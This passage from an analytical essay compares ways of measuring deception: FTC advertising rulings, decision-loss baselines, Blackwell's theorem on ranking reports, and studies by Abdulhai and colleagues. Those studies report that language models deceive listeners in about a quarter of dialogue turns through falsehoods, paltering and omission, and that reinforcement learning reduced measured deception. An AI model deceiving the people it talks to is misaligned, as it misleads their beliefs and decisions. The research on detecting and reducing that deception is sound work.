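Two FTC decisions that Craswell compares show how useful information can affect whether the FTC bans a claim. In 1984 the FTC considered a claim that a mail-order device gave "significant improvements" in fuel economy. The device was unlikely to produce more than a very small improvement, and then only in extremely old cars, so the FTC banned the claim. Two years later it considered a claim that heat detectors offered a "significant" increase in safety over smoke detectors. Heat detectors performed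 better only in a few highly unusual cases, and one expert called the extra protection "marginal at best". The FTC allowed the claim, reasoning that some consumers would consider even a little extra protection from death or serious injury significant. Commissioner Bailey, who dissented in part, wanted the seller to add that the benefit was real but small. That would have been a better message with little apparent downside, and the decision-loss definition seems to favour her view unless the extra words would have put off buyers who needed a heat detector.

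The weakness of this baseline is that it leaves out people whom nobody could easily have helped. In the numerical example, the longer advertisement still misleads 40 people, who each lose 20. The FTC's policy letter quotes a 1963 ruling which suggests that a few people may believe all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. Under that ruling, selling American-made pastry under that name is not legally deceptive, but someone who paid extra for an import has still lost money.

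It also matters whose costs a critic counts. The definition Rubin quotes leaves open whether an advertiser's lost sales count as a cost of changing the advertisement. If they do, the most profitable deceptions will often be too expensive to correct. Rubin treats the definition as a guide to which cases regulators should bring, and tentatively recommends that they act only against statements that are actually false.

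### With deeper reasoning

The receiver might also have heard the same message and understood the speaker better. If *a*⁺*(m)* is what she would then have chosen, the baseline is

$$V_b(s) = u\big(a^{+}(m), s\big)$$

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses this baseline for simulated players who differ in how deeply they reason about each other. In one simulation, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money in each of 12 rounds. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. She assumes that the sender either makes random offers or raises his offer after a rejection. If she thinks the offers are random, she accepts all of them, because rejecting one won't improve the next.

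A sender who reasons one level deeper can predict all this. He starts with a generous offer, which a sender following the simple rule would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. He then cuts his offers sharply, and she keeps accepting. On average he keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than she expects, depending on his preferences.

Alon and colleagues define the victim's regret by comparing her with a receiver who reasons one level deeper than the sender and so can see through him. The victim can never learn how that receiver would have done, so they approximate her regret as the reward she expected minus the reward she got. The car example shows how much the two measures can differ. With honest sellers, the ordinary buyer gets what she expects on average, so the approximation gives 0. From the seller who retests without limit, she expects 2.5 per car and gets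 −2, a shortfall of 4.5. A buyer who understood his methods would have declined and got 0, so the ordinary buyer's regret is only 2. The approximation more than doubles the loss, but the victim can calculate it from her own experience, and a persistent shortfall is a sign that she has misunderstood the speaker.

A receiver can also do worse than a deeper reasoner when the speaker isn't trying to trick her. If a naive buyer takes an honest seller's "it passed" as a guarantee against every fault, she may buy a car that a better-informed buyer would have turned down. The keen buyer's loss depends on what she would have concluded by reasoning more deeply. She might have realised only that this seller reports a pass for every car, which makes the message uninformative, and still bought. Or she might have realised that a seller with an undamaged car would have said that it had never been in a crash,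 and declined.

### Which baseline for which question

The table gives each buyer's loss when the seller of the crashed car says that it passed. Except where noted in the table, he knows about the crash and could tell the buyer about it in one sentence, and she would believe him.

| Baseline | Ordinary buyer | Keen buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice on her prior | 20 | 0 |
| Silence, if she reads it as no news | 20 | 0 |
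| Silence, if she reads it as bad news | 20 | 20 |
| The message erased from her memory | 20 | 0 |
| Full knowledge of the state | 20 | 20 |
| What the seller knew, including the crash | 20 | 20 |
| What the seller knew, if only the test result | 0 | 0 |
| The best message he could have sent | 20 | 20 |
| A better message at reasonable cost | 20 | 20 |
| Deeper reasoning about the seller | 20 | 0 or 20 |

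For whole reporting policies, speakers rank the same whether the baseline is the prior or full information. Neither baseline depends on the speaker, so switching between them changes every speaker's average loss by the same amount, which is 5 for the ordinary buyer. Baselines that do depend on the speaker can change the ranking, as a comparison of three sellers shows. A negative loss means that the buyer is better off than under the baseline.

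| Seller's policy | Loss against her prior | Loss against full information | Loss against what he knew | Loss against a buyer who knows his policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests once, knows only the result and reports it | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the car's exact condition but reports only the result of one test | −2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Retests until the car passes, and she assumes one test | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

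The first two sellers help the buyer equally, since she hears the same reports from both. But only the second could have spared her an average loss of 3 by telling her everything he knew. The retesting seller's 4 is the 2 she would have gained from his full record of tests plus the 2 she actually lost.

A court that wants to compensate a buyer for harm should compare her actual choice with the one she would have made without the message, which may be her prior choice or her choice after silence. On this view the keen buyer may have no claim. Erasing particular observations is useful when a buyer relied on several sources and the court wants to know what one of them contributed.

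For deciding whether to blame the seller, a better guide is what he knew, what he should have found out, and what he could reasonably have said. By that standard, a seller who hid the crash from the keen buyer is as much at fault as one who hid it from the ordinary buyer, since sellers usually can't tell which kind of buyer they are writing to. Two critics may therefore agree about everything that happened, even if one thinks the keen buyer's seller did no harm and the other thinks he behaved badly.

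Someone choosing between advisers can rank them against either the prior or full information. Comparison with the prior also shows whether an adviser is worth listening to at all, while comparison with full information shows how much a better one could still add. The second seller in the table looks as good as the first by both measures, so a buyer who has to choose between their reports has no reason to prefer either. If she can question one of them, she should choose the second, because he has more to tell her.

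## How regret measures compare with human judgments of deception

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these baselines, the receiver's prior, to define deception for AI systems that talk to people. It then compares this definition with people's sense of when a speaker is being deceptive. The researchers wanted a quantity that a developer could measure in a conversation and train a system to reduce. They argue that checking each statement for truth would not be enough, partly because a false statement can move a mistaken listener closer to the truth or towards the choice that suits her best.

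### Regret against the prior

Abdulhai and colleagues treat the conversation as a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. In their main example, that person is a seller who tells a buyer about some features of a house, and she decides whether to sign up for a viewing. He can't see what she believes or how far she trusts him, so he has to work it out from what she does. Like the car buyer, she updates her prior after each message, using her own model of how the seller chooses what to say, which may be wrong.

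Regret is the reward the listener would have had by acting on her prior, minus the reward she gets when she listens:

$$\text{Regret}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\,a_L^t \sim \pi_L(b_L^0)}\big[r_L(s,a_L^t)\big] \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\,a_S^t \sim \pi_S,\; a_L^t \sim \pi_L(b_L^t)}\big[r_L(s,a_L^t)\big]$$

Here *s* is the true state and *r_L* is the listener's reward. The speaker chooses messages *a_S* by a rule π*_S*, and the listener chooses actions *a_L* by a rule π*_L* that depends on her beliefs, which are *b*⁰ at the start and *bᵗ* at step *t*. Abdulhai and colleagues print the two sums in the opposite order, which would make regret negative when the listener ends up worse off. In their text, however, they call a speaker deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. The version above follows the text.

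This is the decision loss measured against the receiver's prior, except that the formula fixes the state and averages over the messages the speaker might send in it. For the honest seller who tests each car once, the ordinary buyer's regret is about 6.7 if the car has crash damage (a loss of 20, one time in three), 5 if it needs a gearbox and −10 if it is sound. By this definition the seller is deceptive when he has a bad car to sell and altruistic when he has a good one, although he behaves the same way in both cases. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that equating deception with a worse reward for the listener may seem strange, but they answer that the definition can handle white lies and misleading truths if the reward function is chosen carefully.

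### Task regret and belief regret

Regret measures use two kinds of reward. Task regret uses the payoff from what the listener does, such as viewing a house she turns out to dislike. Belief regret uses the accuracy of her beliefs, so it is positive when the conversation leaves her further from the truth than she was before.

A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a viewing is worth +2 to a buyer if the house has a garage and −2 if it doesn't, plus +2 if the neighbourhood is quiet or −4 if it is noisy. She gives a garage and a quiet neighbourhood a probability of 0.5 each, so she expects a viewing to be worth 0 − 1 = −1 and would stay at home. In fact, the house has a garage and the neighbourhood is noisy, so a viewing would be worth −2. Her belief error is the gap between her probability and the truth, summed over the two features, so it starts at 1. She believes whatever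 the seller says and infers nothing from what he leaves out.

| What the seller says | Does she view the house? | Task regret | Belief regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a garage (true) | Yes | 2 | −0.5 |
| The neighbourhood is quiet (false) | Yes | 2 | +0.5 |
| It has no garage (false) | No | 0 | +0.5 |
| It has a garage and the neighbourhood is noisy (both true) | No | 0 | −1 |

When the seller mentions only the garage, he is altruistic by belief regret, because the buyer now knows one more fact, but deceptive by task regret, because that fact persuades her to make a wasted trip. If he falsely says there is no garage, he is deceptive by belief regret, because she is misinformed, but altruistic by task regret, because she stays at home as she should. What counts as deception therefore depends on the choice of reward function, and Sobel's objections to using the prior apply to both versions.

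In one such conflict, the listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall, but her beliefs about the things that affect her reward get better. Abdulhai and colleagues leave open whether the speaker has deceived her.

### Ratings from 50 people

To test which version is closer to ordinary judgment, the researchers generated conversations in three scenarios: a house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between two colleagues. Their formal model produced the speaker's moves, and a language model turned them into natural sentences. Each of 50 people read 10 conversations from each scenario and rated how deceptive each one was from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked three language models of the time to judge the same conversations.

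The table gives each measure's correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | House sale | Nutrition advice | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task regret | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Belief regret | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Fitted combination of the two | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LLaMa | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
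| Google Bard | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Belief regret correlated more strongly than task regret with human ratings of deception in every scenario, and in the house sale its correlation was about twice as high. Only that correlation was strong. Belief regret accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in ratings (the squared correlation) in the house sale, 14 per cent in small talk and 6 per cent in nutrition advice, while task regret accounted for 12, 7 and 3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the correlations were weakest in the nutrition scenario because it was unclear how the listener would interpret what she heard, which made the ratings noisy.

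Abdulhai and colleagues take the higher correlation of the combined measure as confirmation that both beliefs and payoffs matter to people. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because they fitted the combination to human ratings by regression. A regression on two measures can't do worse than either measure alone on the data used to fit it, and they report no check of the fitted weights on new ratings. Adding task regret raised the correlation by only 0.03 in the house sale. It raised it by 0.12 and 0.11 in the other two scenarios, which is harder to dismiss as an effect of fitting, particularly with 500 ratings in each.

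Task regret may also have been at a statistical disadvantage. A buyer choosing between viewing a house and staying at home loses nothing unless the conversation changes her choice. If it doesn't, task regret is 0 whether the seller tells her one small lie or five large ones, while belief regret rises with each lie. Since people could give any rating from 1 to 5, a measure that is 0 for many different conversations was unlikely to match their ratings closely. Decisions with more options, such as how much to offer for a house, would be a fairer test.

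### Five measures on 60 dialogues

A group with some of the same members ran a larger comparison the next year. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had language models talk to each other in four tasks. A seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asked someone to give up some or all of a two-dollar bonus, and two players bargained over books, hats and balls that they valued differently. One model in each conversation played the possible deceiver, and the other played a listener whose instructions gave no reason for suspicion.

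The comparison with human judgments uses 60 dialogues, 15 from each task. Twenty people recruited online rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers tested five measures, all of which depend on a language model reading the dialogue.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's turns that the judging model considers deceptive | 0.672 |
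| Deception rating | Average rating of the speaker's turns from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of the speaker's turns that contain false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | Average size of the change in the listener's beliefs per turn | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's belief error over the conversation, per turn | 0.788 |

In the formulas for the last two measures, φ is the list of true features, each 1 or 0, *bᵗ* is the model's estimate of the listener's beliefs about those features after turn *t*, and *n* is the number of turns. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences across features.

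$$\text{Deceptive regret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert b^t - b^{t-1}\rVert_1 \qquad \text{Belief misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \varphi - b^n\rVert_1 - \lVert \varphi - b^0\rVert_1\Big)$$

The researchers attribute deceptive regret to their 2024 paper, but despite its name, it is a different quantity from the regret in that paper. It includes neither a payoff nor the truth, and it can never be negative, so it is high when a listener learns a great deal from an honest speaker. In one of their own examples, a buyer wants a big house with no garage, basement or backyard, in a neighbourhood that isn't quiet. She first believes the house has all five features. The seller truthfully tells her that it is big and quiet with a backyard, but has no garage or basement. The estimates of her beliefs change by 2, 3 and 1 features at successive steps, so the deceptive regret is 2, which is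 high for this task. Her belief error falls from 2 to 0, so the belief misalignment is −0.67, which correctly indicates that the seller did not deceive her.

He would not count as deceptive under the 2024 definition either. The buyer decided against a viewing, and she would presumably have done the same with her starting beliefs, which made the house look even less suitable. Her task regret is therefore 0, and her belief regret is negative.

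Abdulhai and colleagues attribute deceptive regret's lower correlation with human judgments to its baseline. Deceptive regret uses the listener's prior beliefs, which may be poor at the start of a conversation, while belief misalignment compares beliefs with the truth. This explanation is incomplete because belief misalignment also subtracts the listener's initial error, so the two measures share a baseline. They differ because only belief misalignment distinguishes a change towards the truth from a change away from it. The lower correlation therefore isn't evidence against using the prior as a baseline. It also doesn't show how people weigh payoffs, since none of the five measures includes the listener's payoff.

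The gap between the two correlations is also small for a sample of 60 dialogues. Treating each dialogue as one observation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret. The researchers call belief misalignment the best measure in all four tasks, but they report only one overall correlation for each measure. They acknowledge that 20 annotators may disagree about long and complicated dialogues, and that their measures may miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity.

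### What the belief scores contain

Belief misalignment also depends on a language model's guesses about what the listener believes, and some of those guesses look wrong. The researchers use one of the charity dialogues to show that their measure detects deception by omission. The charity worker says nothing false, so the deception count is 0, but he never tells the donor that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks the staff the donor imagines. The belief misalignment is 0.25, and the donor gives $1.50.

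According to the belief estimates printed with the example, however, the donor held both of those false beliefs before the worker spoke, so leaving them in place adds nothing to the score. The whole 0.25 comes from two other changes. She wrongly comes to believe that only 65 per cent of donations reach children, and she stops believing in a planned community kitchen that the worker talks about throughout. The measure therefore gave the result the researchers wanted for reasons that have little to do with the omission. The prior baseline has the same weakness in the case of the worn tyres and the hidden gearbox.

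A laptop example is more convincing. A customer asks a support agent whether the machine has a touchscreen, and the agent replies that the panel is "responsive" and "feels intuitive and modern". The agent is similarly vague about weight and battery life. The customer ends up believing the laptop has all five features she wants, but it has only two. The deception count is again 0, though Rogers and colleagues would call this paltering. Belief misalignment is 0.6. She then says she will trust the recommendation, so she probably suffers a decision loss as well.

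The house task raises another doubt about the scores. The researchers gave each model different instructions about honesty. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.47 for belief misalignment when told to lie, 0.68 with no such instruction and 0.75 when told to be honest. Five of the eight models scored lower when told to lie than when told to be honest. The researchers suggest that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may have added so many caveats that they confused the listener. The belief estimates may also be too noisy to tell honest sellers from dishonest ones reliably.

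The researchers rescale these scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes them easy to misread. In the house task, raw scores run from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a conversation that leaves the buyer's accuracy unchanged scores about 0.67. The average for the task was 0.42, which would mean that buyers typically ended up closer to the truth than they began. The paper's main claim, that language models deceive in about 26 per cent of turns without being told to, matches the average deception count across the four tasks. That figure comes from the judging model's verdicts on individual turns, which agreed less closely with human ratings than belief misalignment did.

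The researchers also used belief misalignment to train Llama-3.1-8B. They applied reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score, with a penalty for leaving the buyer further from the truth. On new house dialogues, the trained model's misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a fall of 77.6 per cent. Its reward on the sales task was 0.40, compared with 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues say that this was not a significant sacrifice, and the scores do vary widely between dialogues. Training the model only on a filtered set of dialogues kept the task reward at 0.52 and brought misalignment down to 0.25. These results show that training can reduce measured misalignment, but the researchers give no human ratings of the trained model's dialogues and don't report whether the buyers made better decisions.

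### How much the ratings can decide

Only the 2024 study compared task regret with human judgment, so the direct evidence about payoffs comes from 50 people and three invented scenarios. In all three, people's ratings followed the listener's beliefs more closely than her payoffs. The 2025 study supports the finding about beliefs, with the reservations above.

The study's design also left out some of the cases in which beliefs and payoffs are most likely to conflict. The researchers kept the features of each house independent, so a buyer could not infer one from another. They explain that connected features would have made deception hard for annotators to judge. For example, a seller might truthfully say that a house has many bathrooms, and a buyer who needs bedrooms might assume it has many of those too. Or the seller might falsely call a small house big, and the buyer might correctly conclude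 that it has plenty of bedrooms.

They add that when features are independent and the buyer trusts the seller, additional correct information always raises her expected reward. As Good's theorem implies, this is true on average over the features she hasn't heard about, but not for every house. In the earlier example, the true statement about the garage lowered the buyer's reward by 2, even though having a garage is independent of noise.

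The raters were also judging whether the speaker was deceptive, not how badly the listener was misled. "Deceptive" is partly an accusation, so a rater may consider what the speaker was trying to do, even if the listener came to no harm. Since Sobel also ties deception to beliefs, the result is unsurprising. It counts against decision loss as an account of what people mean by "deceptive", but not as a standard for regulators. To find out whether people think of misleading in terms of decisions, researchers would have to ask about misleading itself, and vary how much a false belief harms the listener while keeping the belief the same. That would also show how people treat false beliefs that don't affect any decision.

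There appears to be no published replication of either comparison. *Deception in Dialogue*, listed at the ICLR machine-learning conference for 2026, is the 2025 study under another title. *Evolving Deception* (2026) does compare automated measures with human ones, in a simulation where two AI agents bid for a client's contract. Two human experts counted the distinct deceptive claims in the conversations, and their counts correlated at 0.89 with those of an auditing model. The experts also agreed with the simulated client about which bidder to choose 96 per cent of the time. But they did the same tasks as the models, using the same criteria, so the agreement shows that people and models can count deceptive claims in the same way. It doesn't show whether people would judge a bidder by its claims, by what the client came to believe, or by what the client lost by hiring it.

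## Comparing reports for every possible decision

Calculating a decision loss requires the receiver's options and payoffs. A critic may not know these, and neither may a seller who writes to strangers. But for some pairs of reporting policies, a critic can show that one serves every receiver at least as well as the other, whatever decision they face. In two papers from the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when this is possible.

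### Reports as tables

Blackwell called any source of information an experiment. When there are only a few possible messages, an experiment can be written as a table showing the chance of each message in each state. This is the table for the honest seller who tests each car once:

| State of the car | "It passed" | "It failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0 |
| Needs a gearbox | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden crash damage | 1/3 | 2/3 |

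Each row sums to one. The table contains no prior and no payoffs, and the wording of the messages doesn't matter. If a seller always said "failed" for a pass and "passed" for a failure, the columns would swap places, and a buyer who knew his habit would learn just as much.

Garbling a report means adding noise that depends on the message but not on the state. Suppose the seller's assistant passes on the test results. He reports every pass correctly, but he rolls a die after each failure and turns one failure in three into a pass. A crashed car now reaches the buyer as a pass with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. In general, report *Y* is a garbling of report *X* if there is a rule *G* for which

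$$P_Y(n \mid s) = \sum_m G(n \mid m)\,P_X(m \mid s)$$

Here *G(n | m)* is the chance of replacing message *m* with message *n*, and it must be the same in every state. The assistant satisfies this condition because he looks only at the test result. His table is identical to that of a seller who allows each car two attempts and mentions only the last result, so for the buyer the second attempt is equivalent to a roll of the die.

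Nobody can undo a garbling by processing the message further. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example with three messages, which could stand for "probably good", "unclear" and "probably bad". Their chances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a good state, and the reverse in a bad state. If someone replaces every "unclear" with a coin toss between the other two, the chances of "probably good" and "probably bad" become 0.75 and 0.25 in a good state, and the reverse in a bad state. If good and bad are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a good state after hearing "probably good" falls from 6/7 to 3/4. The receiver can't recover the difference, because she can't tell which messages came from the coin.

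### Blackwell's theorem

For any two reports *X* and *Y* about the same states, Blackwell's theorem establishes that the following conditions are equivalent.

- *Y* is a garbling of *X*.
- Every receiver expects at least as high a payoff with *X* as with *Y*, whatever her options, payoffs and prior.
- Whatever options a receiver has, any pattern of behaviour that is possible with *Y* is also possible with *X*. A pattern of behaviour is the chance that she chooses each option in each state.

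In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) credited Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman with the idea of comparing reports by what a decision maker could achieve with them. He described each option as a list of losses, one for each state. He proved that a garbling is never better for anyone than the original report, but could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for reports with a finite number of messages, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

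It is easy to show that a garbling can't be better, because a receiver who has *X* can add the noise herself. Suppose that with *Y* she would choose option *a(n)* after message *n*. When she hears *m* from *X*, she can draw an *n* at random with probability *G(n | m)* and choose *a(n)*. Her average payoff in state *s* is then

$$\sum_m P_X(m \mid s)\sum_n G(n \mid m)\,u\big(a(n),s\big) \;=\; \sum_n P_Y(n \mid s)\,u\big(a(n),s\big)$$

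which is exactly what she would have got with *Y*. This is true in each state separately, so it is true on average for any prior. No sensible buyer would roll a die to turn the failures she hears about into passes. But since she could, her best use of *X* must be at least as good as her best use of *Y*.

The converse is harder to prove because it requires deriving one rule for adding noise from a fact about all decisions. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves it using an imaginary game, based on a 1954 book by Blackwell and Girshick. Suppose every receiver does at least as well with *X* as with *Y*. One player, the garbler, chooses how to turn the messages of *X* into messages of *Y*. Her opponent sets a fine between 0 and 1 for each combination of message and state. The opponent's score is the average fine under the garbled version of *X* minus the average fine under *Y*,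 with all states equally likely.

If the garbler knew the fines in advance, she could always keep this score at zero or below. Suppose a receiver must announce one of the messages of *Y* and pay the fine for it. With *Y*, the receiver could announce the message she heard. By assumption, she can do at least as well with *X*. Any rule for choosing an announcement after hearing *X* is a garbling of *X*, so the garbler can use the receiver's best rule.

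Because the game has an equilibrium, the garbler can do equally well if she chooses before she knows the fines. So a single garbling keeps the score at or below zero for all possible fines. Under this garbling, no message can be more likely in any state than it is under *Y*, because otherwise the opponent could get a positive score by fining only that combination of message and state. The probabilities of the messages in each state add up to one, so no message can be less likely either. The garbled version of *X* is therefore identical to *Y*.

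Conversely, if *Y* is not a garbling of *X*, at least one possible receiver would do better with *Y*. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows how to construct such a receiver. The patterns of behaviour possible with *X* form a convex set, and at least one pattern possible with *Y* lies outside it. A flat surface can separate that pattern from the set, and the coefficients in the surface's equation are the payoffs of a receiver who prefers *Y*.

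### Ranking reporting policies

A parts dealer faces a different decision about the same cars. She can order a gearbox in the hope of selling it to the car's owner, which gains her 2 if the car needs one and loses her 1 if it doesn't. On the prior, she expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 from ordering, so she doesn't order. The next table gives the value of five reporting policies to her and to the two car buyers, assuming all three know which policy the seller follows. Value means the gain over having no report, so the keen buyer's figures leave out the 1 she already expected from buying.

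| Seller's policy | Ordinary buyer | Keen buyer | Parts dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the car's exact condition | 5 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Tests every car twice and reports both results | 3.33 | 5.33 | 0 |
| Tests every car once and reports the result | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Retests once after a failure and reports only the last result | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Retests until the car passes and reports only the pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

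Each policy is a garbling of the one above it. Someone who knows a car's exact condition could imitate the two tests by randomizing the results for crashed cars. Someone with two results could ignore the second. The sellers who retest change some or all of the failures into passes. As a result, no column rises from one row to the next, and by the theorem the same holds for any other receiver added to the table.

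The seller who retests once after a failure already had the result of the first test. Reporting that result would have served every receiver who understood his policy at least as well, and some of them better. A critic can establish this from the two tables of message probabilities, without knowing what any buyer wanted the car for. With the single-test policy as the baseline, the average decision loss from his policy is zero or positive for each of these receivers.

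False statements don't necessarily make a policy worse by this standard. Suppose a seller who tests once also knows about the gearboxes, and falsely says that every car with a bad gearbox failed its test. A buyer who knows his habit avoids those cars, so his policy is worth 3 to the ordinary buyer instead of 2, and 0.2 to the parts dealer instead of 0. His report is not a garbling of the test result, because it also depends on the gearbox. But his policy is not better for everyone. A scrap merchant who gains 1 from a crashed car and loses 1 on any other would expect 0.2 from the honest policy, because a failure would prove crash damage, but nothing from the lying one.

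Leaving out who supplied a piece of information is also a garbling. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) show this for aggregate ratings and summaries written by language models in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*. One of their examples has three equally common sources, which could be three reviewers of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. One is always right, one praises everything and one criticises everything. Anonymous praise raises the chance that the product is good from 1/2 to 2/3. If the reviews are signed, a reader becomes certain a third of the time and learns nothing otherwise.

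A shopper who gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one gets 1/6 on average whether reviews are signed or anonymous. A shopper who gains 1 from a good product but loses 3 from a bad one also gets 1/6 on average with signed reviews, but she never buys after an anonymous one. Hiding the reviewers' names therefore leaves the first shopper no worse off and the second worse off, and it can't benefit any shopper who knows how common each type of reviewer is.

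### Reports that cannot be ranked

Suppose a seller can send only one of two reports. Report A gives the result of a single roadworthiness test. Report B indicates only whether the gearbox has failed.

Report A is worth 2 to the ordinary buyer and nothing to the parts dealer. A pass raises the dealer's probability of a bad gearbox to only 0.25, at which she would lose 0.25 on average by ordering a gearbox. A failure rules out a bad gearbox, because cars whose only fault is the gearbox always pass.

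Report B is worth 0.4 to the dealer, who orders a gearbox for the one car in five that needs it and gains 2 each time. But it is worth nothing to the ordinary buyer, who declines whether the gearbox is good or bad. Even if the gearbox is good, the car has a 0.625 chance of being sound and a 0.375 chance of crash damage, so buying has an expected payoff of 6.25 − 7.5 = −1.25.

Neither report is a garbling of the other. Report A doesn't distinguish sound cars from cars with bad gearboxes, and adding noise that doesn't depend on a car's condition can't restore that distinction. Report B likewise doesn't distinguish sound cars from crashed ones. Whichever report the seller sends, one of the two receivers would have been better off with the other, so which report leaves people worse informed depends on whose decision a critic considers.

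Cases like this are common. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) notes that requiring one report to be better in every decision problem leaves many pairs without a ranking. Even two tests for the same fault often can't be ranked. Suppose a stricter inspection passes only one crashed car in ten, but also fails one in five of the cars without crash damage. The ordinary buyer would prefer this inspection because it raises her expected payoff from 2 to 2.6. The keen buyer, who values a sound car at 16, would have an expected payoff of 5 with either test. With the other payoffs unchanged, anyone who values a sound car at more than 16 would prefer the original test, because they would lose more by missing a sound car.

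The error rates that a buyer can achieve with each test show why. With the original test, she can reject two-thirds of the crashed cars without rejecting any undamaged ones, which is impossible with the stricter inspection. With the stricter inspection, she can reject 90 per cent of the crashed cars if she also rejects 20 per cent of the undamaged ones. If she used the original test and also rejected one in five of the passing cars at random, she would reject the same share of undamaged cars but catch only 73 per cent of the crashed ones. Blackwell showed that when there are only two states to tell apart, a critic needs to compare only the two kinds of error, which here are accepting crashed cars and rejecting undamaged ones.

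He also proposed a weaker comparison that covers only receivers with a fixed number of options. That doesn't help with reports A and B, since the buyer and the dealer have just two options each. Judging the reports by the accuracy of the receivers' beliefs doesn't help either. A proper scoring rule measures a forecast's accuracy in such a way that people expect the best score when they state their real probabilities. There are many such rules, and a critic might ask whether one report leads to better scores than another on all of them. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) points out that this comparison amounts to Blackwell's, so some proper scoring rules favour report A and others favour report B. A critic who judges by beliefs therefore has to decide which errors matter most, just as one who judges by decisions has to decide whose payoffs to use.

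Whether two reports can be ranked also depends on what else the receivers know. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) shows that adding the same independent information to two unranked reports can make them comparable. In the car example, suppose every receiver has already learned from a mechanic whether the gearbox works. Report B then adds nothing, so report A is at least as good for every receiver. Report A is also worth more to the ordinary buyer, 3 instead of 2, because she can now avoid cars with bad gearboxes as well as those that fail the test. Blackwell proved in 1951 that adding an independent report never reverses an existing ranking.

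### Limits of the ranking

The theorem ranks policies by their average results, so a receiver can be better off in a particular case with the worse policy. Testing once is better on average for every receiver than retesting until the car passes, but the ordinary buyer still loses 20 on a crashed car that passes and 5 on every car that needs a gearbox. She would have bought neither kind of car if she had known that the seller always reported a pass. To judge one message in the actual state, a critic needs a separate, interim comparison.

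The ranking also assumes that the receiver knows the policy. Allowing each car three attempts at the test and reporting those that still fail is more informative than silence, but a buyer who thinks each car was tested only once still loses money. A receiver who knows the policy but doesn't follow Bayes' rule can also do worse with a more informative report. Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that a person who overreacts to news may be worse off with some information than with none, because she is too quick to abandon the choice she would have made without it.

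The ranking of reports doesn't depend on the receiver's prior, but a receiver whose prior is wrong can do worse with the better report. Suppose the ordinary buyer visits a dealership where 60 per cent of the cars have crash damage, 20 per cent need a gearbox and only 20 per cent are sound, but she still believes the original figures. If the dealership tests each car once and reports the result honestly, she buys the cars that pass and loses 3 on average for every car she considers. If she knew that the dealership retested every car until it passed, she would buy nothing and lose nothing. The theorem guarantees that the better report has the higher expected payoff according to her own probabilities, which are wrong here.

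The ranking also doesn't show how much better one report is than another. Retesting once after a failure makes the report worth 1.33 less to both car buyers and no less to the parts dealer, and another receiver could lose far more. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) explains that when one report isn't better than another for everyone, the statistician Lucien Le Cam's measure, called deficiency, shows how far the ranking is from holding.

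Counting copies gives another measure of size. If 25 independent draws from one source are better for everyone than 100 from another, the first source is at least four times as informative in large samples. Immorlica and colleagues use this measure to work out how many anonymous reviews can make up for the missing names. They assume that a product is either good or bad and that no reviewer's praise is evidence against it. By their formula, if the average review is right 75 per cent of the time for good and bad products alike, about five times as many anonymous reviews as signed ones are always enough. If the average review is right only 51 per cent of the time, the figure is about 100. (A remark in the paper gives 8 and 200, which doesn't match the formula.) The result depends on the assumption about praise. If half of the reviewers always told the truth and the other half always lied, one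 signed review would reveal whether the product was good, but no number of anonymous reviews would help.

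## Which false beliefs harm which receivers

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel compares single messages in the true state rather than whole reporting policies. He works out when a worse belief must lead to a worse choice.

### Deceptive, strongly deceptive and damaging messages

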